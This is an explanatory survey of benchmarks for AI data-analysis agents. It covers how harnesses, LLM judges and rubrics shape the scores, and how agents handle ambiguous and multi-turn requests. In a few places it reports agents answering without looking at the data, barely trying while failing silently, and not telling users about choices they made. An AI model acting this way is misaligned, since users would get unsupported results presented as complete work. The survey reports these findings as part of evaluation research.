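Lai and colleagues added two other tests to help locate mistakes. The first tests pipeline design. An LLM judge reads the agent's code and counts how many of the necessary steps, such as the seven above, it contains. The second has 633 sub-tasks, each of which gives the agent the right files and a smaller question about one step, such as which calendar years appear in the radiocarbon table.

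The sub-tasks can show exactly where an analysis fails. One environmental task asks how many beaches remained safe for swimming from 2002 to 2023, and one of its sub-tasks asks how many beaches there are. Two agents failed that sub-task. The "Beach Name" column includes the sampling point, as in "Cliff Pond (DCR) @ Main", so one beach can appear under several names. Later calculations could not correct a wrong count of beaches.

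Lai and colleagues got the first results with DS-Guru, a simple harness they wrote as a baseline. They ran OpenAI's o3 model in three versions of it.

| What o3 received | End-to-end | Pipeline design | Sub-tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| File names only, one attempt | 5.9% | 39.8% | 10.7% |
| Samples from the files, one attempt | 16.7% | 41.7% | 17.3% |
| Samples, then error messages and further attempts | 25.0% | 38.0% | 22.1% |

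Given only the file names, o3 wrote code that contained about 40% of the necessary steps. Seeing the data hardly changed that figure but made the answers much better. The design score therefore seems to reward a sensible outline, which a model can often write without looking at the data.

It also gives every step the same weight. In the potassium task, a program scores six out of seven whether it skips the interpolation, which makes its answer wrong, or an unnecessary cleaning step, which does not.

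Newer results make the design score look even less useful as a guide to accuracy. *Same Context, Different Agents* (Sourati, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on KramaBench and four other benchmarks. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 82.4% end to end but only 35.8% for pipeline design, slightly below o3's design score in 2025. GPT-6 Astra scored 81.0% and 45.7%. The two studies used different harnesses and judges, so small differences between them mean little, but the end-to-end score more than tripled while the design score barely changed. This is probably because the list of steps comes from one reference solution, so an agent that inspects a file and finds nothing to clean can lose credit for not writing cleaning code.

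The sub-task scores have a similar weakness. In its best version, o3 scored lower on the sub-tasks than on the whole tasks, which suggests that a correct analysis doesn't have to include every sub-task. Some sub-tasks depend on how the reference program works. For example, one sub-task for the potassium question requires the row numbers that need cleaning.

### The same model in seven harnesses

The first KramaBench results showed how much the harness can affect a model's score. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 8.3% in DS-Guru, which samples each file once before the model starts. It scored 55.8% in smolagents Deep Research, an open-source harness from Hugging Face that lets the model open files and change its approach as it works. The same change raised o3's score only from 25.0% to 28.1%.

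Lai and colleagues also tested agents on disguised tasks, in which they replaced real names and numbers with invented ones. Claude's score fell from 55.8% to 12.8%. They suspect that the model had been relying on facts learned in training. The invented names may also have made some tasks harder, because knowledge of American geography doesn't help in interpreting a made-up place.

In a more systematic comparison, *Fail Loudly* (Yan, Deng and colleagues, September 2026) ran seven harnesses on KramaBench with the same models and allowed each up to 25 rounds of decisions per task. The paper's own harness, RADAR, came first.

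| Harness | GPT-5.6 Luna, all files | DeepSeek V4-Flash, all files | DeepSeek V4-Flash, right files only |
|---|---|---|---|
| DS-Guru | 0.221 | 0.158 | 0.183 |
| Data Interpreter | 0.283 | 0.301 | 0.382 |
| AutoGen | 0.415 | 0.372 | 0.522 |
| smolagents Deep Research | 0.504 | 0.532 | 0.545 |
| DS-STAR | 0.530 | 0.484 | 0.580 |
| DA-Agent | 0.610 | 0.467 | 0.511 |
| RADAR | 0.738 | 0.723 | 0.747 |

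On KramaBench, GPT-5.6 Luna's score varied by more than 50 points out of 100 depending on the harness. Within one harness, RADAR, switching between Luna and DeepSeek V4-Flash changed the score by 1.5 points. The model still matters, since the older GPT-4.1 mini scored only 46.0 in RADAR. But readers can learn very little about Luna from a KramaBench score reported without the harness.

RADAR first indexes the files and records which parts it has inspected. The model then works using eight types of operation, such as loading a table or running a query, and RADAR checks many of these before they run. Suppose a query keeps the rows where the country is "United States". If RADAR has a complete list of the values in that column, and the list contains only "USA" and "Canada", it rejects the query and shows the model the list. If it has seen only part of the column, it lets the query through. In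 most other harnesses, the query would return an empty table, and the model would have to work out why.

Yan and colleagues also tested RADAR with parts switched off. Its score with DeepSeek V4-Flash fell from 72.3% to 64.6% without the checks and repairs, and to 61.6% without the initial exploration of file contents. Both versions still beat the other six harnesses.

RADAR's lead may be inflated because Yan and colleagues designed RADAR, and people usually tune their own system more carefully than its competitors. DS-Guru is a deliberately minimal baseline, so it widens the range of scores at the bottom. Even without these two systems, scores with Luna run from 0.283 to 0.610. The order also changes with the model. With DeepSeek V4-Flash, smolagents Deep Research beats DA-Agent, but with Luna it loses.

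A harness can help one model and hurt another. Sourati and colleagues started with a single agent, then added a planner, which gives parts of the task to specialist agents, and a verifier, which checks their results. This raised GPT-5.5's KramaBench score by 45 points on average. As a single agent, GPT-5.5 had scored only 22.2%, because it answered 89% of the tasks without opening a file or running any code. The new arrangement forced it to collect evidence. GPT-6 Astra already collected evidence as a single agent, and its score fell by 6 points under the new arrangement.

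### All the files or only the right ones

Evaluators can run each task twice, once with the whole data lake and once with only the files that the reference solution uses, to measure how much choosing the wrong files lowers agents' scores. For RADAR with DeepSeek V4-Flash, supplying the right files raised the score only from 0.723 to 0.747, so most of the remaining errors must have another cause. An agent with the right file can still pick the wrong rows, misunderstand a code, or calculate the wrong quantity.

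In another environmental task, for example, the agent has to find how often bacteria levels at a particular beach exceeded the limit in the summer of 2016, following instructions for filling in missing values. The file marks missing values with the letter "M". An agent that doesn't notice this can have the right file, follow the instructions as it understands them, and still get the wrong answer.

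The benefit of supplying the files depends on the harness. AutoGen, which coordinates several agents, gained 15 points in the same experiment. In the earlier tests by Lai and colleagues, o3's score in DS-Guru rose from 25.0% to 43.7%, and from 9.3% to 61.0% on the legal tasks alone. DS-Guru puts a sample of every file into the prompt, so samples from the 136 files in the legal data lake leave little room for the relevant ones.

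*SANA* (2026) divides an agent into planning, search and data analysis, and replaces one part at a time with a better or worse version. On 83 adapted KramaBench tasks, upgrading the data-analysis part from the standard to the ideal version raised GPT-5.4 nano's score from 63.9% to 87.9%. Upgrading search from the most basic version to the ideal one raised the score only from 85.5% to 87.9%.

These results apply to fairly small collections. Astronomy accounts for 1,556 of KramaBench's 1,764 files but only 12 of its tasks. The archaeology tasks have five files to search and the biomedical tasks have seven. On a data platform as large as OpenAI's, finding the right table could be a much larger part of the problem.

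### What DABStep, DA-Code and DSBench add

DABStep has 450 questions about payments data, 72 easy and 378 hard, and adds a rulebook for answering them. Most of the hard questions involve fees. The benchmark supplies 138,236 transactions, a table of fee rules, and a manual of about 22,000 characters (Ye, 2026, *Which Part of the Context Layer Does the Work?*). The manual explains, for example, that an empty field in a fee rule means the rule applies to every value, so a rule with no card scheme covers all card schemes. An agent that searches only for rules naming a particular scheme will miss this rule and report a plausible but wrong fee.

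This made the questions much harder. In the first scores, reported in *DABstep* (2025), OpenAI's o4-mini did best on the hard questions, answering 14.55% correctly, compared with 76.39% of the easy ones. In the comparison by Yan and colleagues, RADAR reached 47.1% on the hard questions with DeepSeek V4-Flash, and DS-STAR came second with 22.8%.

Ye tested how much of the difficulty comes from the rules. The agents could look up definitions of terms and fees, but in one version Ye deleted the text of the definitions and left the lookup tools unchanged. Restoring the text raised accuracy on the hard questions by 26 to 36 points for all four models, and the best reached 77.4%. Pasting the same knowledge into the prompt worked less well, apparently because the models missed the relevant rule in a long document.

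Some systems have scored much higher by preparing for this particular benchmark. Ye found that the 450 questions follow only 113 patterns, with different merchants, months and amounts, and that 12 patterns cover half the benchmark, so a developer can write a tool for each common pattern in advance. The top system on the validated leaderboard scored 89.95% on the hard questions using helper functions that its developers had checked against known answers. The database company MotherDuck has reported results between 98.6% and 100% in its own tests.

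*Meta-Reflective Evolution Effectively Improves Production AI Systems* (2026) describes extensive preparation of this kind, in which an automated process repeatedly rewrote the instructions and tools of an agent built on Snowflake's data platform. By the end, a small database procedure had become a Python program about ten times as long, with 14 modes for different calculations. The agent answered 286 of 300 questions correctly, but these were apparently the same questions that had guided the rewriting.

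This is a reasonable way to build a product for a company that asks the same kinds of questions every month, but it is weak evidence that the agent could handle an unfamiliar rulebook. Adyen has closed the validated leaderboard to new entries and announced a second version of the benchmark.

DA-Code covers a wider range of work, with tasks in data cleaning, machine learning and exploratory analysis, and 78 of its 500 tasks require a chart. To grade a chart, a program can compare the plotted data and settings rather than a single number, as *AgenticDataBench* does. When Huang and colleagues introduced DA-Code in 2024, the best model scored 30.5%. In the September 2026 comparison, seven harnesses with DeepSeek V4-Flash scored between 20.1% and 52.9%. The best of them, RADAR, produced a result for 98.4% of the tasks, so unfinished tasks account for very little of its lost score.

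DSBench, which Jing and colleagues introduced in 2024, contains 466 analysis questions from financial-modelling contests and 74 prediction tasks from Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions. The analysis questions come with long descriptions, spreadsheets and sometimes images. The best agent at the time answered 34.12% of them correctly.

A small test suggests that agents have improved a lot since then. In *Can Codex Handle Real-World Data Analysis?*, Qiu, Wei and Yan (2026) gave OpenAI's Codex eight DSBench questions in July 2026, and it answered all of them correctly. They chose the questions by hand, and eight is too few to estimate a success rate. An agent that solves 70% of such questions would get eight in a row about 6% of the time. Codex also answered five of nine DABStep questions correctly, and it solved two of the four it missed once the researchers added the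 correct definitions to the prompt.

### Scores in late 2026

The best KramaBench scores have risen from 55.8% in the first tests to more than 80%. In October 2026, Sourati and colleagues reported 82.4% for Claude Opus 5.5, 81.0% for GPT-6 Astra and 78.5% for Claude Sonnet 5.5. All three scores are slightly above the 76.75% that Lai and colleagues measured for human data practitioners. The models worked in a simple loop with ordinary tools, without anything like RADAR's checks. A strong model may need much less help from its harness than Luna or DeepSeek V4-Flash did.

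The three scores are too close to rank the models. With 104 tasks, each task is worth almost one percentage point. If the tasks were a random sample of similar work, a score of 80% would have a margin of error of about eight points.

Progress has also been uneven across domains. GPT-6 Astra scored 93.1% on the wildfire tasks but 50.0% on archaeology, and both Claude models also scored 50.0% on archaeology. The archaeology tasks have only five files to search, so finding the data is unlikely to be the obstacle. Some of the tasks may be hard, and others may be ambiguous, like the question about potassium.

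A model's settings can matter as much as its harness. GPT-5.4 scored 37% in the main experiment, where its reasoning mode was off by default. With reasoning set to medium and everything else unchanged, it scored 72%. A recent model may therefore score low because of how the researchers configured it.

Companies' own tests show a similar pattern. Plotly's *Two Years of LLM Progress on Data Analysis*, updated in November 2026, reports results for 71 models on 43 questions, all in the same harness. Plotly sells data-analysis software and wrote the questions. GPT-4o (November 2024) passed 20 questions, GPT-5 (August 2025) passed 35, and GPT-5.6 Sol (July 2026) passed 39. Four models from the autumn of 2026 passed all 43, so the test can no longer distinguish between the best models.

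## How is an analysis graded when several answers are defensible?

Many questions that companies and researchers ask have no single right answer. For example, a sales manager at a drinks company might ask which types of outlet should get more contracts and which should get fewer. One analyst could rank the outlets by how often they meet their sales targets, while another could give more weight to customer complaints. Each has to write a report that explains what they measured, what they found and what the company should do.

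Because a program cannot compare a report with an answer key, evaluators use a rubric, a reference answer that the grader treats as one of several good answers, or a comparison with other reports on the same question. An LLM judge usually does the grading.

### DAComp's two kinds of task

The outlet question comes from *DAComp* (Lei, Meng and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 210 tasks. Of these, 110 involve data engineering, which means writing and maintaining the programs that turn a company's raw records into tidy tables. The agent designs a set of programs in 30 of the data engineering tasks, builds one from scratch in 30, and changes an existing one in 50. The building and changing tasks have right answers, so the benchmark runs the code and checks the tables it produces.

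GPT-5 did best on these tasks in 2025. When it built programs from scratch, it earned 62% of the credit if each program received correct inputs, but only 31% if the programs had to use one another's outputs and a mistake cancelled the credit for everything that depended on it.

The other 100 tasks are open-ended analyses. The agent gets a database, typically with four tables and 85 columns, and has to deliver a report. At least three annotators worked on each question's rubric. They divided the question into requirements and each requirement into smaller parts. For each part, they listed different sound methods, called "paths". An average rubric has about 13 paths and 22 items to score.

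The judge chooses the path that best fits the report and applies only the items on that path, so an agent that uses one accepted method loses no points for not using another. The items cover completeness (whether the agent carried out the step), accuracy (whether it did so correctly) and insight (whether it drew a reasonable conclusion). The rubric writers had to run the analysis themselves before finishing a rubric, so that the accuracy items could include the correct figures.

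### From a requirement to points

In one task, the agent must compare four sales regions across three types of customer from 2015 to 2017, then advise where to expand. The first requirement includes measuring market penetration, which the agent can base on sales or orders. The sales path has three items.

| Kind of item | What the report must contain | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | A definition of sales penetration, with figures for each year and a three-year average | 1 |
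| Accuracy | Figures that match those of the rubric's writers, such as about 29.72% for consumers in the West | 2 |
| Insight | At least three valid conclusions about market position | 1 |

Suppose a report defines sales penetration, gives all the figures and draws three conclusions, but wrongly puts consumers in the West at 35%. It gets the completeness point and loses both accuracy points. If the judge considers the conclusions valid, it also gets the insight point, for a total of two out of four.

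The whole rubric is worth 15 points. If the report earns all the others, its rubric score is 13/15, or 87%. This makes up 60% of the final score:

final score = 0.6 × rubric score + 0.4 × comparison score

For the comparison score, the judge compares the report with five baseline reports, which the team made by combining the outputs of several language models. It considers readability, analytical depth and charts, and uses this formula:

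comparison score = max(0, better − worse) / (better + same + worse)

A report that is better than three of the baselines, equal to one and worse than one scores (3 − 1)/5, or 0.4. With that comparison score, the report on sales regions would get a final score of 0.6 × 0.87 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 68%.

### How Lei and colleagues checked the judge

The judge is Gemini 2.5 Flash. To test it, experts graded 300 reports and other outputs from eight models, using more than 7,000 rubric items. The intraclass correlation was 0.925 between experts, and 0.890 between the judge and the experts. Lei and colleagues used the version of this statistic that penalises a uniformly harsh or lenient judge.

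Experts agreed less about style. The weighted kappa between them was only 0.60 for readability, and the judge agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other. The judge was also consistent across eight gradings of the same reports, with a standard deviation below 0.35 points for each model's overall score.

These checks show that the judge applies the rubric much as people do, but they cannot show that the rubric rewards the right things, because the people and the judge used the same one.

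Replacing DAComp's judge with another model hardly changed the ranking of the agents, but it changed their scores considerably. GPT-5's score ranged from 53.7 to 71.6, depending on the judge. DAComp scores are therefore useful mainly for comparing agents graded by the same judge.

### DAComp's scores

The table shows some of the results for open-ended analysis, all from 2025 and all in the same harness.

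| Model | Accuracy | Readability | Analytical depth | Charts | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 43.8 | 43.6 | 76.8 | 27.4 | 50.8 |
| Kimi-K2 | 33.6 | 62.2 | 63.8 | 14.4 | 41.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30.3 | 51.6 | 35.8 | 13.4 | 34.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 33.0 | 37.3 | 35.0 | 11.5 | 34.3 |
| o3 | 29.5 | 25.2 | 23.8 | 7.3 | 28.2 |

(In the test of different judges, GPT-5 scored 56.1 with the usual judge, rather than 50.8. Lei and colleagues do not explain the difference.)

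Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-V3.1 were almost equally accurate, but Kimi-K2 scored more than seven points higher overall. Most of that gap comes from the comparison with the baseline reports. On the rubric items alone, using the benchmark's average weights, the gap would be about two points.

A newer model, GPT-5.6 Luna, scored slightly higher in *Charts as Epistemic Actions for Experience-Driven Agentic Data Analysis* (2026), with a final score of 54.3 (46.6 for accuracy and 7.7 for charts). The paper's method, which gives the agent lessons from earlier analyses, raised the final score to 59.8.

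Better charts explain only a small part of that gain. On their own, lessons about analysis raised the final score to 58.7 and accuracy to 50.3. Adding lessons about charts raised the chart score from 10.4 to 27.6 but the final score by only one point. This supports the paper's claim that the method does more than polish the reports.

### DSAEval's tasks and weights

*DSAEval*, which first appeared in January 2026, has 641 problems based on 285 datasets. Language models wrote the questions and reference answers from textbooks and popular Kaggle notebooks. Automatic checks and two expert reviewers then rejected 1,780 of the 2,421 candidates, for reasons such as vague wording or a result missing from the reference answer. Just over half of the remaining problems are labelled as data analysis, and the rest include forecasting and image recognition. Some problems have a single right answer, such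 as the number of images in each part of a dataset.

The agent works in a notebook for up to 20 steps and then writes a report. The judge receives the question, the reference answer, the agent's code and report, and any charts. Its instructions describe the reference as only one possible solution. It gives marks out of ten for reasoning, code and results, which combine as follows:

overall score = 0.3 × reasoning + 0.3 × code + 0.4 × result

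A correct result of the same quality as the reference gets only 5 or 6 for results, and the top marks go to work that is much better, for instance because it has "publication-quality visuals". An agent with 10 for reasoning, 10 for code and 6 for results would therefore get 0.3 × 10 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.4 × 6, or 8.4 out of 10.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first of 13 models with 8.16, ahead of MiMo-V2-Pro (7.91) and GPT-5.2 (7.71). Ministral-3-14B came last with 5.18.

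The choice of judge mattered too. Three doctoral candidates graded all 641 of Gemini 3 Pro's solutions and gave an average of 7.3. Doubao-Seed-1.8, one of three models considered as judges, gave the same solutions an average of 8.9, so the team dropped it. The final scores are the average of the other two, GPT-5.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Together they differed from the human consensus by 0.36 points on a typical solution. Both ranked Claude Sonnet 4.5 first, so it is less likely to have won because Claude Haiku 4.5 favored a model from its own family. However, the doctoral candidates graded only one agent, and the model judges may be less reliable on reports written in a different style.

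### Grading complete projects

A benchmark from February 2026 requires a complete data-science project. The model chooses one of three public datasets from the city of Toronto, proposes a research question, writes code to download, clean and test the data, and produces a paper with figures and references. It does this in nine steps and is given the relevant part of the rubric at each one.

The rubric has 17 categories worth 45 points in total. A reproducible workflow is worth the most, at five points. The abstract, the introduction, the description of the data, the discussion and the results figures are worth four points each. Avoiding words such as "delve" and "crucial" earns one point.

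Recent models generally did well on the structured parts of the work but differed considerably on the parts that needed judgement. Claude Opus 4.6 was the most consistent, and its five projects all scored between 84% and 87%. GPT-4o, a much older model, scored between 13% and 48%.

These scores come from an automatic grader based on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which the researchers had adjusted to match human marks on earlier projects. Its totals came within 10% of the human totals. On 40 projects that people had also marked, it gave an average of 25.4 points, while a grader based on GPT-5.2 gave 20.3. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.85, so the graders mostly ranked the projects similarly and differed largely in strictness.

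### Can a polished report with a flawed analysis score well?

It can in all three benchmarks, although they differ in how much protection they offer.

DAComp's accuracy items contain figures that the rubric's writers calculated in advance, so the judge does not have to work out whether 35% is right if the rubric gives 29.72%. But accuracy makes up about two-thirds of the rubric, and the rubric makes up 60% of the final score, so accuracy determines only about 40% of the final score. A report that failed every accuracy item but got full marks on everything else would score about 60%, higher than GPT-5's score in the original tests.

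That is an extreme case, since a judge should reject many conclusions that rest on wrong numbers. But the comparison with baseline reports offers little protection against such errors, because the judge's instructions for readability and depth don't include checking the figures. The readability instructions reward clear formatting, well-placed charts and concise language, and the depth instructions reward several perspectives, sufficient evidence and practical advice.

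DSAEval's judge receives the code, so it can detect a bad calculation even when the report looks good. It also records whether the report matches the code's output, but the overall score has no separate term for this.

In this example, the agent had to clean 732 social-media posts and label each one as positive, neutral or negative with VADER, a tool that looks words up in a dictionary. Cleaning included cutting words down to their stems. In the reference answer, 48% of the posts are positive. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reported 64% because it had used VADER on the original posts instead of the cleaned ones. It also produced a dashboard with eight panels, while the reference had a single pie chart. The judge gave it 8 for reasoning, 8 for code and 7 for the result, for an overall score of 7.6, but it would have scored zero under exact-match grading.

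Claude's method was probably better than the reference's. Cleaning turns "terrible" into "terribl", which VADER does not recognise, so the reference labels "Traffic was terrible this morning" neutral, while Claude labelled it negative. The judge mentioned that the original text preserves context, but it only guessed at why the figures differed and did not establish which were right. It praised the dashboard for "superior analytical depth". A judge that reasons this way could score a worse method just as highly if its charts were equally impressive.

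The benchmark of complete projects has the least protection against overlooking a serious error. About 21 of the 45 points are for writing, referencing and labelling, including the title and abstract. Ten are for explaining the data and measurements and interpreting the results. None of the 17 categories covers whether the numbers are correct. A grader might take off points for a wrong calculation under a category such as the discussion, but a project could contain a serious error and still be well documented, reproducible and pleasant to read.

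Research on other kinds of report suggests that LLM judges do have this weakness. *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026) tested them on long research reports. Their most common error was judging a report on features unrelated to the rubric. They also often gave credit for dense tables and overlooked whether the data were correct or traceable.

Evaluators can reduce the risk by giving the judge more evidence. *From Task Success to Productive Success* (2026) grades reports on tables of data from 1 to 5. Its evaluator also receives excerpts from the record of the code that ran, and the criteria include whether the findings match that record. This should catch an agent that invents a number, but it would not catch the fitness-watch agent that included days with zero steps in its average, because that agent's code did produce the figure it reported.

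### The case for and against rubrics

The main argument for rubrics is that they cover work that an answer key cannot. In DAComp, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 were about equally accurate, so a key that checked only their figures would have given them similar scores, but Gemini's reports were much easier to read and went deeper. Lei and colleagues compare o3 to a calculator because it could compute figures but did not turn them into findings that a manager could use. They also found that agents were best at describing what happened and much worse at explaining why or recommending what to do, which is often what the person requesting the analysis wanted.

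The main argument against rubrics is that they reward what their writers thought of. The penetration item above requires at least three conclusions, so a report with one important conclusion gets no credit on that item. The same rubric gives two points for an expansion plan that covers priorities, steps with measurable targets, the reasons and risks, and a timeline. Under the published instructions, the judge should mark an item as met only if the report satisfies every part of it, so a report that argued convincingly against expanding would probably get neither point.

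To handle unexpected methods, Lei and colleagues collected outputs from five language models and confirmed that the paths in their rubrics covered every approach those models had used. If an agent uses a method the rubric still lacks, they say the judge should consider whether it suits the question, whether the agent carried it out correctly, and whether the conclusions follow. For example, a rubric might expect an analyst to find the main causes of falling sales with a regression, a standard way of estimating how several factors relate to an outcome. An agent that used a machine-learning model and measured each factor's influence could still get credit.

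This is fairer than BLADE, which counts a sound choice against the agent if no expert had listed it. But newer models may use methods that none of those five did, and the judge then has no precalculated figure. Its own judgement therefore matters most when the analysis is unusual. Lei and colleagues reply that such cases are a minority, and that most items have either a fixed figure or a prescribed calculation.

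DSAEval gives the judge more freedom on every problem, which helps agents with good ideas that the reference lacks but makes the scores depend more on the judge's preferences. *Nomad* (2026) found this kind of scoring inconsistent, because a judge asked to score a broad quality, such as originality, focused on different aspects of the report each time. The researchers instead gave the judge a list of yes-or-no questions about specific attributes, which produced steadier results. They also scored a report's usefulness and writing separately from whether the evidence supported it, so good writing could not make up for weak evidence.

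## What changes when the request is ambiguous or the work takes many turns?

Most of the benchmarks described so far give the agent one clear request and grade the result. But analysts often receive vague requests, and they revise their work as they learn more or as the question changes. For *IDA-Bench*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) interviewed professionals who work with data, including a company's finance chief and a kidney specialist. The researchers concluded that cleaning the data and building new measures from it are the most subjective parts of the work, and that earlier results shape how analysts do both.

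An agent has to notice when a request could mean several things. It also has to keep track of which definitions and results still apply after many changes.

### Pairs of clear and ambiguous tasks

In *Ambig-DS*, Stoisser, Boubnovski Martell and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents notice ambiguity. They took clear prediction tasks, in which an agent trains a model on past data and predicts an unknown column for new rows, and made an ambiguous copy of each. They kept the original scoring program, so a lower score on the copy reflects the missing information. The copies of 51 tasks from DSBench hide the target (the column to predict), and the copies of 61 tasks from MLE-bench, a set of Kaggle competitions, hide the metric (the rule for scoring the predictions).

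In one DSBench task, the agent must predict the number of bicycles rented each hour, in a column called "count". In the ambiguous copy, the agent must predict "value", but the training table has two candidates, val_1 and val_2. The real counts are in val_1, while val_2 is a decoy containing the same values reordered according to columns that have little to do with rentals. Noise was then added to try to make both columns equally easy to predict. Neither simple statistics nor other language models could reliably pick out the real target.

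In one MLE-bench task, the agent has to detect cactuses in aerial photographs. The original metric is ROC-AUC, which measures how often a photograph with a cactus gets a higher predicted value than one without, across all such pairs and counting ties as half. In the ambiguous copy, the metric is described only as "a standard evaluation procedure", so the agent does not know whether to submit probabilities or yes-or-no labels.

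Whether the agent submits probabilities or rounds them to 0 or 1 can change the score even if the model is the same. Suppose the model gives two cactus photographs probabilities of 0.9 and 0.45, and two photographs without a cactus 0.4 and 0.1. Each cactus photograph ranks above both of the others, so all four pairs are in the right order and the score is 1. If the agent rounds the probabilities to 1, 0, 0 and 0, two of the pairs become ties, which count as half, and the score falls to 0.75.

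### What one question recovers

Each agent attempted the clear task, the ambiguous copy, and the ambiguous copy again with permission to ask one question of up to 50 words. The agent could look at the data, but not train a model, before asking. Another language model, Claude Haiku 4.6, answered the question truthfully from hidden notes and refused requests for other help.

The table shows the results when the target was ambiguous. A score of 0 means the agent did no better than a simple baseline, and 1 means it matched the best known result.

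| Model | Clear task | Ambiguous | Ambiguous, one question allowed | Wrong target when ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.64 | 0.49 | 0.60 | 39% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.63 | 0.44 | 0.61 | 43% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.61 | 0.32 | 0.52 | 63% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.56 | 0.32 | 0.52 | 59% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.45 | 47% |

The question recovered roughly 60% to 90% of the loss. GPT-5.4 still predicted the wrong target in 24% of runs when it could ask.

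The error rates in the last column are close to chance, since an agent that picks between two indistinguishable columns will be wrong about half the time. No agent could do much better without help, but it could tell the user which column it had chosen and offer to change it. No model did both in more than 4% of its final answers. Gemini 3 Flash explicitly noted the ambiguity in its working in 64% of runs but never invited the user to correct its choice. It named the choice in 75% of its final answers, so a careful reader might have caught the mistake.

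In the bicycle task, Gemini 3 Flash added the two columns together as if they were the counts of casual and registered riders in the original dataset, which add up to total rentals. That would have made sense with the original data, but here it combined the real target with a decoy.

Hiding the metric lowered scores by less. Scores ranged from 0.11 to 0.31 on the clear tasks and fell by 0.04 to 0.09 when the metric was hidden, and asking one question recovered nearly all of the loss. Stoisser and colleagues also report "silent failures" in 16% to 62% of these runs, but these include runs in which the agent barely tried, for example by copying a baseline. GPT-5.4 Nano did so in 49% of runs without a question and 46% with one, and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 33% of both, so most of those failures probably had little to do with the missing metric.

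### Knowing when to ask

When the instructions simply allowed a question, most agents asked one whether or not they needed to. Claude Haiku 4.5 asked on every task, including the clear ones. On the clear DSBench tasks, 88% of its questions were about style.

The team also tried stricter instructions, telling the agent to ask only if it could not solve the task from the prompt and data, and warning it of a penalty for unnecessary questions. The table shows how often each agent asked questions under these instructions.

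| Model | Ambiguous target | Clear target | Ambiguous metric | Clear metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94% | 0% | 70% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 96% | 2% | 16% | 5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 67% | 2% | 5% | 5% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 51% | 8% | 0% | 5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 33% | 4% | 0% | 0% |

Stoisser and colleagues conclude that agents cannot reliably tell when to ask. This holds for most of these models, but Gemini 3.1 Pro came fairly close to the ideal on both kinds of task. The strict wording may also have discouraged reasonable questions about the metric. An agent can build a working model without knowing the metric, so it could plausibly decide the task was solvable as stated.

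### Requests that change the analysis

*LongDS-Bench* tests whether an agent can follow an analysis through a long conversation. Each turn is a new request and the agent's answer, and the agent's variables and tables remain in memory between turns. The benchmark has 68 tasks, averaging 33 turns each. Its designers mostly used OpenAI's Codex to convert public Kaggle notebooks into conversations, and expert reviewers checked the results.

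The requests affect earlier work in several ways. The examples below use the fitness-watch data from the first section and initially define an active day as one with at least 8,000 steps.

| Kind of request | What the agent has to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Carry over | Keep using the latest definition | "Are weekends more active than weekdays?" |
| Update | Replace the definition from now on | "Count a day as active from 10,000 steps." |
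| Counterfactual | Change it for this turn only | "What if the cutoff were 5,000?" |
| Rollback | Answer from an earlier version | "Go back to the first cutoff and recompute." |
| Composition | Combine several of these operations | "Use the first cutoff, but the revised list of days." |

The designers removed many reminders of earlier filters and definitions from the requests, then checked that each question still had only one right answer. On average, the earliest turn a request depends on comes about 11 turns before it.

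In one 36-turn task, the agent looks for promising markets for Netflix. At turn 12, it has a score for each market. The user later introduces a penalty for markets that depend heavily on a few directors. At turn 24, the user wants to see the penalty's effect, so the agent has to take the top markets from turn 23 but use their scores from turn 12.

Suppose the figures are as follows and the user wants the average score of the current top three markets without the penalty.

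| Market | Score at turn 12 | Penalty | Score at turn 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 82 | 12 | 70 |
| Brazil | 80 | 15 | 65 |
| Japan | 78 | 2 | 76 |
| Spain | 74 | 1 | 73 |

The current top three are Japan, Spain and India. Their scores at turn 12 were 78, 74 and 82, so the right answer is 78. An agent that uses the current scores will report 73. One that goes back to turn 12 for the ranking as well as the scores will choose India, Brazil and Japan, and report 80. Both wrong answers look plausible, and the code for each would run without an error.

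### How accuracy falls

An LLM judge compares each answer with a reference and gives credit only if all the required figures are right. In May 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest at 48.5%, followed by GPT-5.4 at 43.5%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 41.6%, Kimi K2.6 at 39.7% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro at 32.0%. Human reviewers checked 450 answers and agreed with the judge on 93% of them.

Accuracy fell by nearly 47 percentage points between the first tenth of a task and the last. Averaged over the five models, accuracy was 44% for requests that set up something new, 32% for updates, 29% for counterfactuals and 22% for rollbacks. Length may not explain the whole drop, because later requests can also be harder and draw on more earlier results.

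Codex sorted 3,207 wrong answers by their main cause. Between 52% and 69% of each model's errors came from mishandling earlier work, rather than from ordinary mistakes in coding, planning or reasoning. The largest group was errors that agents carried forward from an earlier turn. For example, if an agent calculated the director penalty wrongly, every later ranking that used the penalty could be wrong too. Agents also often used the wrong version of a table or definition. They forgot a rule altogether less often, which suggests that a longer memory would not solve the problem alone.

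Agents also did less work per turn as the conversation went on, which gave them fewer chances to notice earlier mistakes. To test whether a fresh start would help, the team cleared GPT-5.4's variables once during each task but kept the conversation history. Accuracy on the remaining turns rose slightly in tasks where the agent had originally been doing poorly or moderately well, and fell substantially where it had been doing well.

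The team attributes this pattern to resets removing both damaged tables and useful ones. That is plausible, but chance could produce some of it. The team grouped the tasks by their original scores, and unusually low scores tend to rise on a second attempt while unusually high ones tend to fall.

The harness also affects scores here. On a sample of 12 tasks, GPT-5.4 scored 65.6% in Codex and 57.0% in the benchmark's simpler harness.

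### Letting a language model play the user

The requests in *LongDS-Bench* are fixed in advance, so the user cannot respond to what the agent does. Other benchmarks simulate the user with a language model that receives private information about the task and talks to the agent.

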